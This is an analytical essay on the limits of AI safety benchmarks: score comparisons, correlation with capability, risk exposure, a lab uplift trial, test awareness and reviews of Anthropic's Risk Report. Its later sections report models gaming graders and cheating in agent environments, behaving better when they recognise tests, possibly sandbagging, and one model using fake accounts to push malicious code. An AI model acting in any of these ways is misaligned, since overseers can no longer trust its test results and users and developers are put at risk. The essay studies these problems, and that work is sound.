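Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives o3 a score of 0.92 for responses that were "not unsafe". Safety scores depend on the choice of prompts and judge, so these two figures alone don't show that o3 gave unsafe responses more than six times as often as Claude Opus 4.1.

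The two companies' scores don't show which model is safer, because the companies used different prompts and their own definitions of an acceptable reply. OpenAI's figure also comes from its "challenging" refusal test, which the *GPT-4.5 system card* describes as more difficult than OpenAI's standard one.

A fair comparison uses the same prompts, judge, instructions and threshold for both models. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 comes much closer to this standard. On the same test, Opus 4 scored 97.27% (±0.43 points) and Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% (±0.29 points), so the rate of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The gap of 1.5 points is too large to be sampling error, whether those margins are standard errors or 95% intervals. However, the grader could produce the same gap by wrongly flagging an extra 1.5% of Opus 4's replies.

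Models also need to be tested with the same set-up for their safety scores to be comparable. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with using the model through the API without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the API doesn't get those instructions automatically.

A test that gives every model the same prompts can still favour one model if its designers chose prompts that another model had failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers designed the prompts in one jailbreak test to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. Part of Astra's lead over them may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Other companies' models might also do well on such a test, because models often fail on different prompts. Mishra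 and colleagues found 509 prompts that made at least one of seven models respond harmfully, but only 18 worked on all seven.

A company choosing between two current models could avoid most of these problems by running both on prompts from its own field, using its own system prompt and the same judge for both. It would also need people to check a sample of each model's replies. If the judge wrongly flags about 14% of safe replies, the company could estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points by checking 130 safe replies per model. That is enough to reveal a badly biased judge, but too imprecise to show whether a difference of one or two points between the models is real.

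## Whether safety scores measure safety, capability or risk

Even if the company's checks confirm that one model gives fewer unsafe replies than the other, the score alone isn't enough evidence that the model's developer did better safety work, or that the model is unlikely to cause harm in the company's product. A model can do better on a safety test simply because it knows more, and a low failure rate can still add up to many harmful replies if enough people make dangerous requests.

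### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. They took the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and applied principal component analysis, the method behind Epoch AI's "Claudiness" result. They used the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores, as the capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

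For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then calculated the rank correlation between the safety score and the capability score.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
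| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by a judge | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −0.88 |

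The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with them at 0.8 therefore resembles them at least as much as they resemble each other. Ren and colleagues put around half the safety benchmarks they examined in this group. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

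"Safetywashing" treats correlations below 0.40 between safety and capability scores as low. With 26 models, two unrelated scores would show a correlation of up to about 0.39 in either direction 95% of the time, so the low results are compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is larger, because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and hardly count as independent. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is expected, since WMDP is a knowledge test with its scale reversed. The sycophancy result is more informative, showing that the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

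Much of the pattern fits the distinction between capability and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while the sycophancy test measures what it tends to do. Two versions of the same benchmark can also differ in this way. BBQ asks questions about people from stereotyped groups. In its ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names someone is probably relying on a stereotype. Scores on this version had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other version, the passage contains the answer, so it is largely a reading test, and the correlation was +0.77. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second version as a safety metric.

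Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 70% of answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score also depends on accuracy, so a more capable model can score better without being better calibrated, as three imaginary models show.

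| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 5 points | 0.05 |

The third model has the best Brier score but is the only overconfident one. Among the real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

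### What the correlations can't show

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability across past models depends on those models as well as on the benchmark. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have often had more safety training, so the two kinds of score could rise together without one causing the other. If developers removed weapons-related knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive without any change to its questions. A researcher could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to compare.

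Ren and colleagues accept that the correlations can change, and they recommend measuring them again whenever new training methods come into use. They mainly want to predict which safety problems will shrink as models improve, so that researchers can work on the others. But that prediction could be wrong if safety training produced the improvement, because the improvement might stop once researchers moved on.

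The results for base models partly answer the objection. In these models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA, 0.64 with MT-Bench and −0.66 with sycophancy. Differences in later safety training can't explain those figures, because a base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a chat assistant.

An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer dangerous doses, and patients benefit whether or not anyone was working on safety. But the improvement doesn't show that the developer has found a safer way to build models. To show that, researchers would need to compare models of similar capability, or test one model with and without the safety method. Ren and colleagues think that rules requiring such comparisons are too easy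 to ignore once a benchmark becomes popular, and prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design.

The correlations are dated, because all 26 models are from 2024 or earlier. Later work supports the general warning that safety scores can reflect capability, but it doesn't support the same verdict for every safety benchmark. In the 2026 audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, R-Judge looked like a capability test under one metric but not under another, and AgentHarm still predicted safety under jailbreaks after an adjustment for capability.

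### From a failure rate to a level of risk

Engineers usually describe risk by how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most measure neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A reply that insults someone can therefore count the same as one that helps to injure someone.

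The benchmarks also mostly test for known dangers. In 170 of them (81%), the designers fixed the kinds of harm and the ways of triggering them in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known problems, for example with programs that keep rewriting a prompt until it works. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated, so a model can pass all the usual tests and still fail in a way that none of them covers.

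The remaining limitation is that safety scores measure harm only indirectly. A test designer chooses prompts to represent a danger, a grader turns the replies into a number, and each step can lose something that matters. Halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related. Most of the benchmarks (68%) also test single exchanges, although some harms develop over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

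They propose a simple way to bring test results closer to real use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from one benchmark and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies the formula to their inputs. (Their published results for violence and sexual content differ, apparently because of arithmetic errors.)

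| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

In the test, the model answered sexual requests about seven times as often as requests about self-harm. In real use, by this estimate, it would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. It also assumes that every answer is a failure, which is doubtful because a good reply to someone in distress isn't a refusal. Finally, it leaves out severity, and 11 harmful replies about self-harm could matter more than 9,000 sexual ones.

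A second example includes severity, in the form of money. HarmBench gives GPT-4 Turbo a failure rate of 0.6% on requests for copyrighted text. Yu and colleagues assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are jailbreak attempts. They also assume that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, with average damages of $31,591. The expected cost is

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $13,600 a year

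This estimate is rough, and probably too high in one respect, because most jailbreak attempts aren't requests for copyrighted text. The benchmark supplies just one of the five numbers. A platform with a hundred times as many queries would have a hundred times the expected cost with the same safety score.

The same effect appears in a small benchmark that Yu and colleagues built to test replies to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that Sol's burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large as Sonnet's, because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Per conversation, Sol's burden works out about 30% lower than Sonnet's. A regulator concerned with total harm might therefore look at Sol first, even though a parent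 choosing between the two would have a slight reason to prefer it.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, chiefly that benchmark designers should state which risks they leave out, search for unfamiliar failures, justify their severity scales, record the exact model and judge, and check their assumptions against real use and with the people affected. They also suggest treating a failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. This is sensible for dangers that a test may have missed. For dangers it covers, deliberately difficult prompts could just as well overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

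### Biology scores and help in the laboratory

Tests of dangerous knowledge raise the same problem, because a model's answers matter only if someone can use them. By 2025, frontier models were outscoring experts on written tests of virology and laboratory problem-solving. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work.

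The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet, and 77 to a group that could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

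Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The benchmarks were evidently a poor guide to how much the models would help these users. In written tests, models are given expert questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe. But the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. The trial can't separate these explanations.

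The result is also weak evidence that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

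The models used in the trial are also out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore give a very different result.

### Models that recognise a test

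Good conduct on a safety test may come from a model that behaves well everywhere, or from one that behaves well when it notices a test. Suppose that a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model's successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by nearly half, to about 1.5%. The rate is still 10% for users whose prompts it never mistakes for tests.

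Recent models recognise tests more often than earlier ones did. Anthropic looks for this in transcripts of its automated behaviour audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) cites these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the model's good results.

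Another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, so the drop may reflect obedience as much as caution about being watched.

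On peralice's whole set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. Part of that lead may come from Fable 5.2 being better at spotting traps, rather than from being more honest. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits graders' weaknesses about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

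Organisations that run safety tests can disagree about what the results show. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Training can also make safety scores harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports.

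### Low risk because of limited capability

To show that its models are safe enough to use, a developer therefore needs an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe kinds. One limitation it lists is that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes.

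Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents made the company less certain, regardless of how the models scored on its regular tests.

METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.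 The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

One argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, whatever its inclinations. This can be a good argument, but it has to be made again for every stronger model, whereas evidence of good propensities might carry over. It also depends on the model having tried its best in capability tests, because a model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would look less dangerous than it was.

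METR has already questioned how long limited capability can be relied on to keep risk low in a related area, the automation of AI research. It reviewed that risk in November, with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
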